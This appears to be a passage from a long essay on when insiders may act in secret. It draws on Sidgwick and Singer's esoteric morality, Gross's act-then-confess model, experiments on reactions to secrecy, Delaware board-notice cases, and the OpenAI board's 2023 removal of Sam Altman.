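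Sidgwick was more cautious than this engineer. He thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a private exception would do no harm on the whole, because concealment damages the habit of truthfulness and social disapproval can't restrain acts that nobody hears about. He also observed that when members of a profession relax a moral rule among themselves, they have usually done so for their own convenience rather than for the good of the community. These warnings apply to a small group of insiders who believe that they alone understand a danger.

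Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013). In one of their examples, a soldier has deserted and faces a mandatory life sentence. He begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know what he did, and the general trusts them. The general sends him to work behind the lines and has the records destroyed. The general could not rightly do this openly, because the army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment. If he does it secretly, the children keep their father and the army fights as well as before.

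The example depends on the general being honest and knowing that the secret will hold. With the records gone, nobody can find out whether he spared a desperate father or a friend's son. If he spares ten deserters over a year, the chance that someone talks grows with each one.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer go further. They imagine a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation and use the organs to save four others, with no risk that anyone would ever suspect. They accept that a *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts only by their results, must call the killing right in this case. But they add that real doctors lack this certainty and have weaknesses, and that it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it. They therefore deny that secrecy is wrong in itself, though they would very rarely defend secret killing in practice.

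The philosopher Bernard Williams ridiculed such views as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Governors could discuss a policy with each other and with the imperial government, but not with the people who had to live under it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of this. Administrators in that position, they say, tend to convince themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and they make mistakes that the governed could have pointed out. They treat this as a strong practical reason for openness rather than proof that secrecy is always wrong. That reason may be enough for a safety intervention, since two directors who discuss a dismissal only with each other are in much the same position as the governors.

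John Rawls objected on principle, because he thought of the principles of justice as terms that free people could agree on to govern their life together, and people can't agree to terms they aren't allowed to know. He applied this requirement, the publicity condition, to ethical principles generally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the condition settles the matter by definition. A person can still sensibly ask whether to do something that will have the best results only if it stays secret, even if morality is defined as a public code. Their reply is fair for morality in general, but it has less force for members of a board, who have actually agreed to shared rules and accepted powers on the basis of that agreement.

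Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results, rejects secret morality even when it would maximize the good. *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to the utilitarians de Lazari-Radek and Singer, discusses the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgement, for teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others. But Hooker also allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer challenge this exception with the story of a clever soldier whose slow-witted comrades hold a position only because they believe that nobody may ever retreat without orders. He correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and flees. When a television crew asks why he left, an honest answer would teach the whole army to run at the first sign of danger, so he must lie to prevent disaster. Nearly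 everyone who considers a covert safety intervention believes it will prevent a disaster, so such an exception would free the people it is most important to restrain from the publicity requirement.

Publicly defending secret morality makes a person harder to believe. Singer argued that people should give away everything they don't need, but in a later debate he recommended about 10% of income. Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie* quotes the secrecy paper and concludes that he was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, and a reader of the article pointed out that Singer may just have changed his emphasis. But Singer can't easily clear himself, because someone who practised secret morality would also deny it. A manager known to approve of useful lies will have the same trouble being believed during the next emergency.

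De Lazari-Radek and Singer offer a partial safeguard in their paper. They say that anyone who wants to act on a secret exception should ask whether they would accept someone else secretly doing the same in relevantly similar circumstances. The pharmacist would have to accept that an operations director who was equally sure the drug was safe could put the vials back at night without telling her. If she finds that intolerable, she has a reason to doubt her own plan.

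### Acting first and submitting to judgment

Some people hide a plan only until they have carried it out. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) develops a theory of such cases for governments. He starts from the two usual ways a state handles emergencies, which are to apply its ordinary law unchanged or to write exceptions into it. Gross worries that exceptions will outlast the emergency, as people get used to them and courts treat them as precedents. Under his alternative, the *extra-legal measures model*, the rule stays as it is, but officials may break it if they believe the nation's safety requires it, provided they openly admit it afterward.

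The public then decides what to do, directly or through its representatives. It may punish the official or demand compensation for those harmed. It may also approve the act after the fact, which is called *ratification*. Nobody can guarantee this approval in advance, and Gross considers the uncertainty an advantage because it makes officials more reluctant to break rules.

A factory supervisor without authority to stop the production line might stop it anyway because a machine guard has cracked. Under Gross's model, the supervisor would immediately tell the plant manager, admit breaking the rule, hand over the evidence and accept a disciplinary hearing. Ratification would have to come from someone who could have refused permission, so approval from a friend on the night shift wouldn't count.

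An example with invented numbers shows how the uncertainty is supposed to work. Suppose the judges ratify 90% of justified acts and 20% of unjustified ones. A supervisor who is 90% sure that stopping the line is justified would expect a 17% chance of punishment (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8), while one who is 50% sure would expect a 45% chance. The threat of punishment therefore discourages supervisors who have doubts more than those who are confident, but it does not restrain those who are confident and wrong.

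It also fails if the judges can't tell justified acts from unjustified ones, and success can prevent them from doing so. When directors remove a chief executive and appoint new colleagues, those colleagues owe their seats to the removal and may then vote on whether it was proper. If such judges approve 90% of acts regardless of the evidence, an act based on weak evidence has only a 10% chance of being punished. Success can also mislead independent judges. If a supervisor halts a production line and no one is injured, the judges may credit the supervisor, although there might have been no injuries anyway. If the intervention fails, they may condemn a decision that was reasonable on the evidence at the time.

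Ratification also comes too late for anything irreversible. A government that disapproves of an assassination can only punish the assassin. The argument for acting first is therefore much stronger for a quarantine, which can be lifted, than for destroying stock.

Some critics doubt that officials will ever admit to breaking the law. Governments usually carry out assassinations, torture and unregulated surveillance in secret, sometimes because the methods require it and sometimes because exposure would be embarrassing. An official who can hide an illegal act has little reason to disclose it and face judgment. Other critics object that the model rests on the assumption that good consequences can excuse violating a few people's rights, and that officials would learn from it to treat the law as optional. They would rather experiment with institutions that keep emergency action under legal control.

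Some of these problems are easier to fix within an organization. Colleagues will notice a stopped production line within minutes, so the supervisor can't put off admitting it for long. The company can also name a judge who gains nothing from the result. Unlike Sidgwick's doctrine, a policy of "I may act without permission in an emergency, but I will tell you at once and accept your verdict" can be public in advance. Publishing it removes some of the surprise, since potential blockers know that someone might act without permission, but they still don't know when.

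Sidgwick noticed that people already judge rebellions in a similar way. They think rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, but that governments should always resist it and severely punish the leaders if it fails, because otherwise people would rebel without sufficient cause. Gross's official has one advantage over the rebel, because the verdict on the official doesn't have to depend on who wins.

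### How people react to closed doors

An organization might have the right to act secretly and still find that nobody cooperates afterwards. In experiments, openness does not always produce more acceptance. For *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and three co-authors gave people short invented stories about representatives making decisions in schools. The stories differed in how openly the representatives made and explained their decisions, and the researchers measured how far readers accepted the procedure.

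Both openness and a careful justification after a closed-door decision could increase acceptance. Letting people see the whole process increased acceptance more than a later justification only when the representatives behaved much as theorists of deliberation recommend. An organization whose meetings are full of threats and bargaining may gain nothing by opening them, but explaining the decision afterwards can help. This is encouraging for people who act first and explain promptly. However, the readers were judging a story, and a director whose colleagues deliberately left her out of a meeting will probably be harder to satisfy.

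Transparency can even reduce acceptance. De Fine Licht found signs of this in an earlier experiment on how health services set priorities, *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011). One plausible explanation is that seeing the process reminds people that somebody will go without treatment. Openness can also change the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials who know that citizens can request their documents may talk about awkward matters instead of writing them down, which leaves less for anyone to examine later.

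Travers, Van Boven and Judd found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) that people judging foreign policy gave more weight to information when they believed it was secret, and thought better of decisions based on it. People know that governments have intelligence services, so they have some reason to think secret information is good. A company's employees may not trust three directors in the same way when the directors say they can't discuss their reasons.

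People tend to judge someone more harshly when that person could speak and chooses not to. In *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton ran seven experiments on disclosure in settings such as dating and hiring. Observers trusted people less for declining to answer a question, and thought better of people who admitted to questionable behaviour than of people who withheld the information. Those who withheld it did not foresee this reaction. The experiments concerned personal conduct rather than official decisions, but a board that hides an embarrassing reason may make the same mistake.

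### What people infer from silence

Suspicion of silence doesn't have to be a prejudice. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a board has dismissed an executive, and that employees think it equally likely that the board had strong reasons or weak ones. They believe that boards with strong reasons stay silent 20% of the time, perhaps on legal advice, and that boards with weak reasons stay silent 80% of the time. If the board says nothing, the chance that its reasons were strong is:

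(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%

Because the board stayed silent, employees now see a 20% chance that it had a strong reason, down from 50%, although they have learned nothing about the executive. Their estimate falls just as far when the board has excellent reasons it can't disclose as when it has none.

A good reputation softens the effect. If employees were 90% confident in the board beforehand, the same silence lowers their confidence to about 69%. That is still a considerable loss, and the board will start from that lower figure the next time it needs their trust.

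A public rule can prevent most of the damage. Suppose the company announced years earlier that it never gives reasons for a dismissal until an outside reviewer has finished, and has always followed that rule. Boards with strong reasons and boards with weak ones are then equally silent, so employees learn nothing from the silence and their belief stays at 50%. Delayed disclosure of central bank loans can work similarly if the delay applies to every borrower. Second-order publicity therefore helps with acceptance as well as with the right to act, but only if the rule predates the secret, because a board that adopts it on the day of the dismissal appears to be hiding something.

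Real people don't always draw these inferences. Jin, Luca and Martin, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), had pairs of people play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and the other had to guess it. Players tended to reveal good numbers and withhold bad ones, and many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence until they had received repeated feedback. An organization may therefore avoid suspicion the first time or two it leaves a decision unexplained, but employees will be more suspicious once they have learned that earlier silences concealed weak reasons.

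If the board can't publish its reasons, it can show them to a reviewer whom the employees trust and who is free to call them inadequate. In the example, suppose the reviewer endorses 90% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones. An endorsement would raise the employees' belief from 20% to about 53%, slightly above its level before the dismissal, without revealing anything about the executive. An endorsement from a reviewer who approves every case would leave it at 20%.

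## Board action without notice under Delaware law

If directors dismiss a chief executive without warning, a court may rule the dismissal invalid, even if employees accept it. Delaware judges have decided many such disputes. Their rulings are a good test of the argument for secrecy, since the excluded person can sue and a judge then explains in public whether the secrecy was fair. The rulings matter well beyond Delaware because many American companies incorporate there, as did OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose board removed Sam Altman.

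These disputes usually start in the Court of Chancery, where a single judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The judges ask whether the directors had the legal power to act, and then whether they used it fairly, a test lawyers call *equity*. A dismissal can fail the fairness test even if it followed all the company's rules.

### Meetings, notice and acts that a court can undo

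A board holds a *regular meeting* on a schedule or at a time it has agreed. Somebody calls a *special meeting* for a particular occasion, as a company's president might after discovering a fraud. Directors have no general right to notice of a regular meeting, so they have no right to see its agenda in advance. For a special meeting, a company's bylaws (its internal rules) usually require notice to every director.

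Directors must be given notice of a meeting so that the board can deliberate. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) traces this reasoning to a 1915 ruling about a board that met without telling one director. The court presumed that the missing director might have dissented and changed the majority's mind. In 1972 a judge applied the same reasoning to a chairman who told a director that a meeting would be postponed and then held it anyway. But in 1983 another judge refused to help a director whose colleagues had called a meeting on the spot, because the director had two lawyers with him and knew the issues well.

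If a court finds that directors acted unfairly, the consequences depend on whether the act was void or voidable. A *void* act has no legal effect, and nobody can validate it later. A *voidable* act stands unless someone challenges it successfully, and shareholders can cure it by approval, as Vice Chancellor Will explained in *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025). The challenger can also lose the right to complain by waiting too long or by behaving as if the act were acceptable (*acquiescence*). Unfair treatment of a fellow director normally makes an act voidable, so if people act first and seek ratification afterwards, there is some chance that the act will stand.

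### A founder with the votes to stop the plan

*Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) closely fits the argument for acting before an opponent can block the action. Adlerstein had founded SpectruMedix, ran it and controlled more than 70% of its votes. The other two directors, Wertheimer and Mencher, were independent. By July 2001 the company couldn't meet its payroll. An internal investigation had upheld a sexual harassment complaint against Adlerstein, and a restructuring consultant told the two directors that Adlerstein was the company's central problem. An investor, Ira Reich, refused to invest unless Adlerstein resigned.

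The two directors discussed the dismissal privately with Reich and called a special meeting for July 9. Adlerstein knew the meeting would cover the shortage of cash, but not that Reich had made an offer or that draft documents were already circulating. At the meeting the directors handed him the terms. He refused them because he would lose control, and admitted he couldn't supply the money himself. They outvoted him, gave Reich's firm a majority of the votes and dismissed Adlerstein as chairman and chief executive.

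The court accepted that the two directors had acted in good faith, that the company faced insolvency, and that no bylaw required them to list the agenda. It still undid their actions, because they had kept the plan from Adlerstein to stop him from using his votes to replace them before they acted. The court said that a director or a controlling shareholder would ordinarily have no right to such a warning, but that someone who was both did.

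Laster thinks this ruling was wrong. If neither position carries a right to advance warning, it is hard to see why holding both should create one, and under the ruling the directors would have had to help Adlerstein remove them. That is a strong objection when applied to the dismissal, because hiring and firing the chief executive is the board's job. It seems weaker when applied to the sale of shares to Reich, which took away the control that Adlerstein's votes had given him. But Laster points out that Delaware boards may sometimes dilute a controlling shareholder who is abusing that power.

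### Silence at a regular meeting

Eldon Klaassen also held most of his company's votes, but his challenge to his dismissal failed. He had founded Allegro, which makes software for energy traders, and in 2007 he brought in two investment firms that paid $40 million for preferred shares. Laster (2013) recounts in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* that the company had told investors to expect revenue of $85 million in 2010 but took in less than $35 million. Two of the other four directors represented the investors, and Klaassen had chosen the remaining two. From August to October 2012, the four considered whether to replace him. They dismissed him at a regular meeting on November 1 and gave his job to one of the directors he had chosen.

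Before the meeting, one of the directors emailed Klaassen to ask whether the company's general counsel could join them to discuss the investors' shares. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*, the Supreme Court concluded that the request was misleading, because the directors wanted the lawyer there to carry out Klaassen's dismissal.

In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless let Klaassen's dismissal stand. Since directors have no right to notice of a regular meeting, he had no right to know that his job was on the agenda. Any deception made his removal voidable at most, and he had acquiesced in the removal. Midpage's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014) lists what he did after losing his job, including helping his successor settle in and negotiating a consulting agreement. He sued more than six months after his removal.

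This outcome gives dismissed executives an awkward incentive to resist from the first day, since those who help with an orderly handover may lose the right to object to how colleagues arranged the dismissal. *Klaassen* also doesn't establish that the misleading email was harmless, because the court never had to decide whether the email would have undone the dismissal if Klaassen had challenged it promptly.

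### Misleading a colleague

*OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016) concerned a physical therapy company whose chairman and chief executive, Morelli, had the right under a contract to name five of its nine directors. After an investigation concluded that he had sexually harassed someone, the board called a special meeting, dismissed him and tried to amend the contract so that he could no longer appoint a majority. Morelli defeated the amendment, regained control and sued four of the directors for not warning him. The trial court found that he had expected the dismissal and come prepared to fight it. It ruled for the directors, reasoning that a right to advance warning would make him a "super-director" who could overrule the board.

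The Supreme Court affirmed the result but disliked the reasoning. It was reluctant to encourage factions to form "Pearl Harbor-like plans" against colleagues, and thought the real issue was whether every director was entitled to fair notice of what a special meeting would consider. Some directors seemed to have concealed the plan to amend Morelli's contract. The court also considered the worry that a director given fair notice will appoint friendly replacements. Jim Hamilton Blog (2016) reports that the court accepted this could happen, but said that other shareholders can sue replacements who betray the company, and that people who join a board during a fight know their conduct will be closely scrutinized. These checks give some protection against a wrongful block, though a lawsuit may come too late if the danger is urgent.

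Laster defends the trial court. Eight of the nine directors had tried to remove an executive after a finding of sexual harassment, and the Supreme Court described them as a clique. Morelli had also asked for more warning than an ordinary director would get.

*Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2021) describes how a dismissed chief executive used a surprise board vote to retake his job. Alex Bäcker had co-founded QLess, which makes software for managing queues, and its board replaced him as chief executive in 2019 with Kevin Grauman. The day before a board meeting that November, an independent director resigned. This left Bäcker and his father with two of the three filled seats, but they needed the third director, Jeff Anderson, to attend for a *quorum*, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Bäcker secretly began planning to fire Grauman, while asking him to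 send out the board papers so that everyone could "do our homework". Anderson attended. Bäcker and his father then fired Grauman, made Bäcker chief executive again and changed the quorum rule to secure their control.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that undid all of the board's actions. Bäcker had implied that he supported certain proposals by asking people to study them, though he knew the board would never consider them. He argued that the meeting was regular and that nobody had to tell Anderson anything. The court replied that it was holding Bäcker responsible for what he had said, and that it saw no reason to allow deception at any kind of meeting.

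The case also shows that the judges tolerate some silence. Bäcker knew that another investor had received bad legal advice about how to fill an empty board seat, and he said nothing. The trial court said it would have had no basis to intervene if he had done only that. Delaware judges therefore distinguish concealment from deception roughly as philosophers do, and they count a misleading half-truth as deception. They were less clear about the consequences. The trial court called Bäcker's actions void, but Delaware Business Court Insider (2021) noted that whether they were void or voidable remained an open question. Laster later read the Supreme Court's decision as making them voidable.

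Three directors in *Ghatty v. Mudili* (October 2025) followed their company's bylaws and still lost. Ghatty, the president of a consulting company called Altumind, called its first board meeting for March 20, 2025, more than three years after the company was formed. His agenda covered missing financial records, possible unauthorized payments, and a proposal to give a bigger role and better pay to Naderi, a director who ran global sales. A week before the meeting, Naderi accused Ghatty of self-dealing and demanded that he sell his shares. Naderi and a fifth director, Mudili, then said they couldn't attend. Ghatty and his two allies met without them and removed both as officers.

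The bylaws required only three days' notice and no statement of purpose, and Ghatty's side had three of the five votes. But Will ruled that Naderi and Mudili kept their offices, because the agenda had hidden the real plan and even suggested that Naderi would be promoted. Ghatty's offer of a video link didn't fix this, since the two had also lost the chance to prepare a defence, consult a lawyer or persuade their colleagues. Ghatty may well have written the agenda sincerely, but after the quarrel it no longer described what he and his allies intended, and they went ahead without correcting it.

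### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

Market Basket is a family-owned chain of ninety grocery stores in New England, with almost $8 billion in annual revenue and more than 30,000 employees. Arthur T. Demoulas became its chief executive in 2008. He ran the business very well but saw little need for a board, and told its directors in 2012 that the company had only one boss. In June 2014, a relative changed sides in a long family feud, giving the branch led by Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board fired Demoulas for refusing to meet with it or provide information.

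The cousins had the votes, but most employees walked out, customers boycotted the chain, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. Eventually all the stores closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, and he got his job back. Laster found that Demoulas led the walkout, though Demoulas has denied any part in it. He had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

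The sisters held about 60% of the shares, and they soon felt shut out too. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three independent directors on the five-member board: Steve Collins, Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes. The three first tried persuasion, asking Demoulas in August 2024 for budgets, a vote on capital projects above $10 million, presentations from other managers, no celebration of the 2014 walkout, and a successor other than his children. He made no concrete progress on any of them. In January 2025 he went around the boardroom asking each director whether they would fire him.

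That April, Hachigian and Collins heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides if anything happened to him. The report came from Demoulas's nephew Michael, who ran a department at the company and had something to gain, since his mother had earlier wanted him at the top of the list of successors. A retired executive had heard the same thing. Hachigian later admitted he hadn't tried to verify either report. Then, without telling the board, Demoulas paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

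The three directors then began to act in secret. They hired a law firm and three public relations firms and started drafting suspension letters. They did not tell Bill Shea, the only other director left and Demoulas's closest friend on the board. On May 16, the board formed an executive committee of the three directors with all of the board's powers. Shea objected that it seemed designed to keep information from him and Demoulas, which it was. Hachigian took the objection as an admission that Shea would have passed the information on. On May 28, the directors told Demoulas, his children, his brother-in-law and his lieutenants that they were suspended with pay. Two days later the full board ratified the committee's actions, but this added little because the same three directors cast all the votes in favour and Shea abstained.

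Demoulas fought back through a spokesperson, whose firm set up a website that published contact details for the directors and sisters. They received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than twenty-five company properties to rally employees, and the company eventually got a court order against them. Meanwhile, the law firm interviewed the directors and twenty-four current and former employees. It concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for another walkout and boycott if he lost his job. The firm was also the directors' own counsel, so its report was weaker evidence than an outsider's would have been, but Demoulas never disputed its conclusions. By September the sisters had removed Shea from the board. After mediation failed, the three remaining directors dismissed Demoulas on September 9, 2025.

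### Why the court upheld the dismissal

By trial, everyone agreed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas, and the only dispute was whether they had used it equitably. In April 2026, Laster ruled for the directors under the *business judgment rule*. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted honestly and on adequate information, and accepts any rational decision, even one the judge would not have made. To overcome this presumption, Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors were biased, careless or acting in bad faith. He argued that they were acting for his sisters. Laster found that the directors had consulted the sisters but decided for themselves, and had restrained the most impatient sister more than once.

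This rule is much easier to satisfy than the argument for covert action, which holds only if the danger is real or at least likely enough. The directors only had to show a rational fear of a walkout. Laster did not believe Demoulas's denials, but he also held that directors may decide for themselves how much to investigate before they act. A board could therefore win under this rule even if it acted on a rumour that turned out to be false.

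Demoulas also objected to the exclusion of Shea. Laster agreed that a director's most basic right is to take part in the board's deliberations, and that forming a committee purely out of hostility to a colleague would be bad faith. But the three directors rationally believed that Shea would pass information to Demoulas and harm the company, and it didn't matter whether they were right. Laster added that a director may have a strong claim if colleagues shut them out for a long time through a committee that has effectively replaced the board, especially once the original reason no longer applies.

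Laster did not find any trickery either. Demoulas complained that the directors had withheld the August 2024 list of requests from another director until the meeting. Because it was a regular meeting, they were allowed not to disclose the list beforehand. Hachigian had said that the closed session would concern "a family matter", and Laster excused this as loosely true in a family company. Delaware law also forbids a majority to settle everything in private and treat the meeting as a formality, but the requests had stayed open for discussion for months. The three had exceeded their authority when they hired the law and public relations firms, but Laster accepted the later ratification.

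The committee was probably the most important step, because without it the three would have had to decide on the suspension at a board meeting that Shea could attend, or exclude him from a decision that belonged to the whole board.

### What directors may hide, and from whom

| Case | Person left uninformed | Lawful power to block | Deception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adlerstein* (2002) | Founder | Yes, through his votes | Disputed | Undone |
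| *Klaassen* (2014) | Founder | Possibly, through his votes | A misleading email | Stood, because he acquiesced |
| *OptimisCorp* (2016) | Chief executive | Yes, by appointing directors | Not about the dismissal | Directors not liable |
| *Bäcker* (2021) | Investor's director | Yes, by staying away | Yes | Undone |
| *Ghatty* (2025) | Two officers | No | Yes | Undone |
| *DSM HoldCo* (2026) | Chief executive and his ally | No | No | Stood |

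Under these cases, directors may discuss a colleague's dismissal privately and raise it at a regular meeting without warning. They may also use a committee to exclude a director they rationally expect to leak information. They may not mislead a colleague about a meeting's purpose through a lie, a half-truth or an outdated agenda. If they call a special meeting, they should say that a dismissal is on the agenda, even if the bylaws don't require it. Good intentions don't excuse breaking these limits, and the risk of insolvency didn't excuse it in *Adlerstein*.

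The judges disagree most about *Adlerstein*. The Supreme Court cited it in *Bäcker* as an example of deception, and Will relied on it in October 2025. Six months later Laster argued that nobody had deceived Adlerstein and that courts should treat the ruling as overruled. A trial judge can't settle that question, so directors who hide a plan from a controlling shareholder before a special meeting still take a serious legal risk. Directors will also find it hard to predict which half-truths a judge will forgive. "A family matter" and "do our homework" were both ordinary remarks that left out the important part. One difference is that the remark in *Bäcker* helped bring a director to a meeting he would otherwise have avoided.

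Under *Adlerstein*, the power to block an action strengthens a person's claim to be told about it, but the later cases mostly make that power irrelevant. The Supreme Court in *OptimisCorp* spoke of equal treatment for all directors, and Will rejected the argument that directors who can't win the vote needn't be warned. The later view seems better, because the 1915 ruling rested on the chance that an absent director would persuade the others, which requires no special voting power. The power to block can still help someone prove that deception mattered. Anderson, for example, only had to show that he would have stayed away.

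A director has a weaker claim to notice if he might block the board's action by means other than voting. Shea couldn't outvote the three directors, but they feared he would warn Demoulas and that Demoulas would then shut the stores. Neither man had a right to stop the board that way. Someone planning a safety intervention therefore has a much better legal case for hiding it from a colleague who would leak or sabotage the plan than from one who would only vote against it.

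Under Delaware law, the safest way for directors to act without forewarning a fellow director is to wait for a regular meeting and say nothing misleading beforehand. This may be impossible if the danger is urgent. Even when there is time, it is hard to do, because someone has to circulate papers, invite the lawyers and answer questions about the agenda, and could mislead the director in doing any of these.

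## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six directors had made the decision without telling him. Nobody stopped the vote, but Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts.

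Much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk alleged that Altman and others had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich themselves. Each side's lawyers asked about the dismissal in ways that suited their case, Musk's to attack Altman's honesty and OpenAI's to attack the directors' competence. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge said the evidence for this finding was so strong that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. Because the verdict was about whether Musk had sued in time, it didn't settle whether Altman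 had misled his board.

### Preparing the vote

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, not to investors. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three members were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

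In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He did not want to call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that he had gathered evidence for about a year. The deposition suggests that the written case took shape later, after Sutskever described his concerns to the independent directors and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

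Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

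Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Some of the claims had passed through several people. For example, Murati told Sutskever why Altman had supposedly left Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, and said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, or an employee who had attended meetings described in the memo. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to these people, and that he had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested that its readers talk to some of the people involved, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

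The independent directors also had their own complaints. In April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) recounts Toner's testimony that the conflict didn't meet the standard the directors had already discussed, and that she thought Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. That October, Toner co-published a paper that presented the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, more favourably than OpenAI's. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

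Altman had some reason to object to the paper, since Toner, a director, had publicly favoured a competitor. Sutskever considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported asking Toner to leave, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

### The vote and the five days that followed

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed a document on November 16 dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Brockman published an account the next day. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday, and that Altman learned on a video call that he had been fired. Brockman, who chaired the board, wasn't on that call. He learned minutes later that the others had removed him from the board. As far as he knew, Murati was the only manager who had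 heard about the dismissal the night before.

The board publicly gave one reason for removing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had no advance notice. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he was "pretty surprised" and that a director should have contacted him beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

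The directors spent the weekend discussing Altman's possible return. On Sunday they announced that they stood by their decision and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff at Microsoft. He told the court that he had wanted to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk.

Employees then threatened to take up the offer. In the first reports on Monday, about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed their letter to the board, and the number later passed 700. Field puts it at more than 750. In the letter, they complained that the way the board had dismissed Altman had jeopardized the company's work. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. According to Observer, he testified that he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed, and called changing sides a "Hail Mary".

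Toner was harder to persuade. By Sutskever's account, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later accused a company lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. When Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

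The directors kept their plan secret from Altman and also from staff and Microsoft, and afterwards they did not disclose most of their reasons. These three kinds of secrecy had different benefits and drawbacks.

### Hiding the plan from Altman

Keeping the plan secret from Altman protected a very narrow majority. With Altman and Brockman opposed, all four remaining directors had to hold firm, because losing one would have left the board tied. If each had an independent 15% chance (an invented figure) of giving way when Altman argued, flattered or threatened, the chance that all four would hold was about 52%. Sutskever did give way within days once the dispute was in the open.

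The directors also had better grounds than most people have for expecting to be blocked. Altman had already tried to remove two of them. According to Heath, Toner also testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a director with AI safety expertise, and that he generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. And she said he could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern. That last point is weaker evidence, since some innocuous explanations are true. But if a chief executive can explain away each incident separately, a board may see the problem only when it puts the incidents together. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described the grounds for his removal as "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause.

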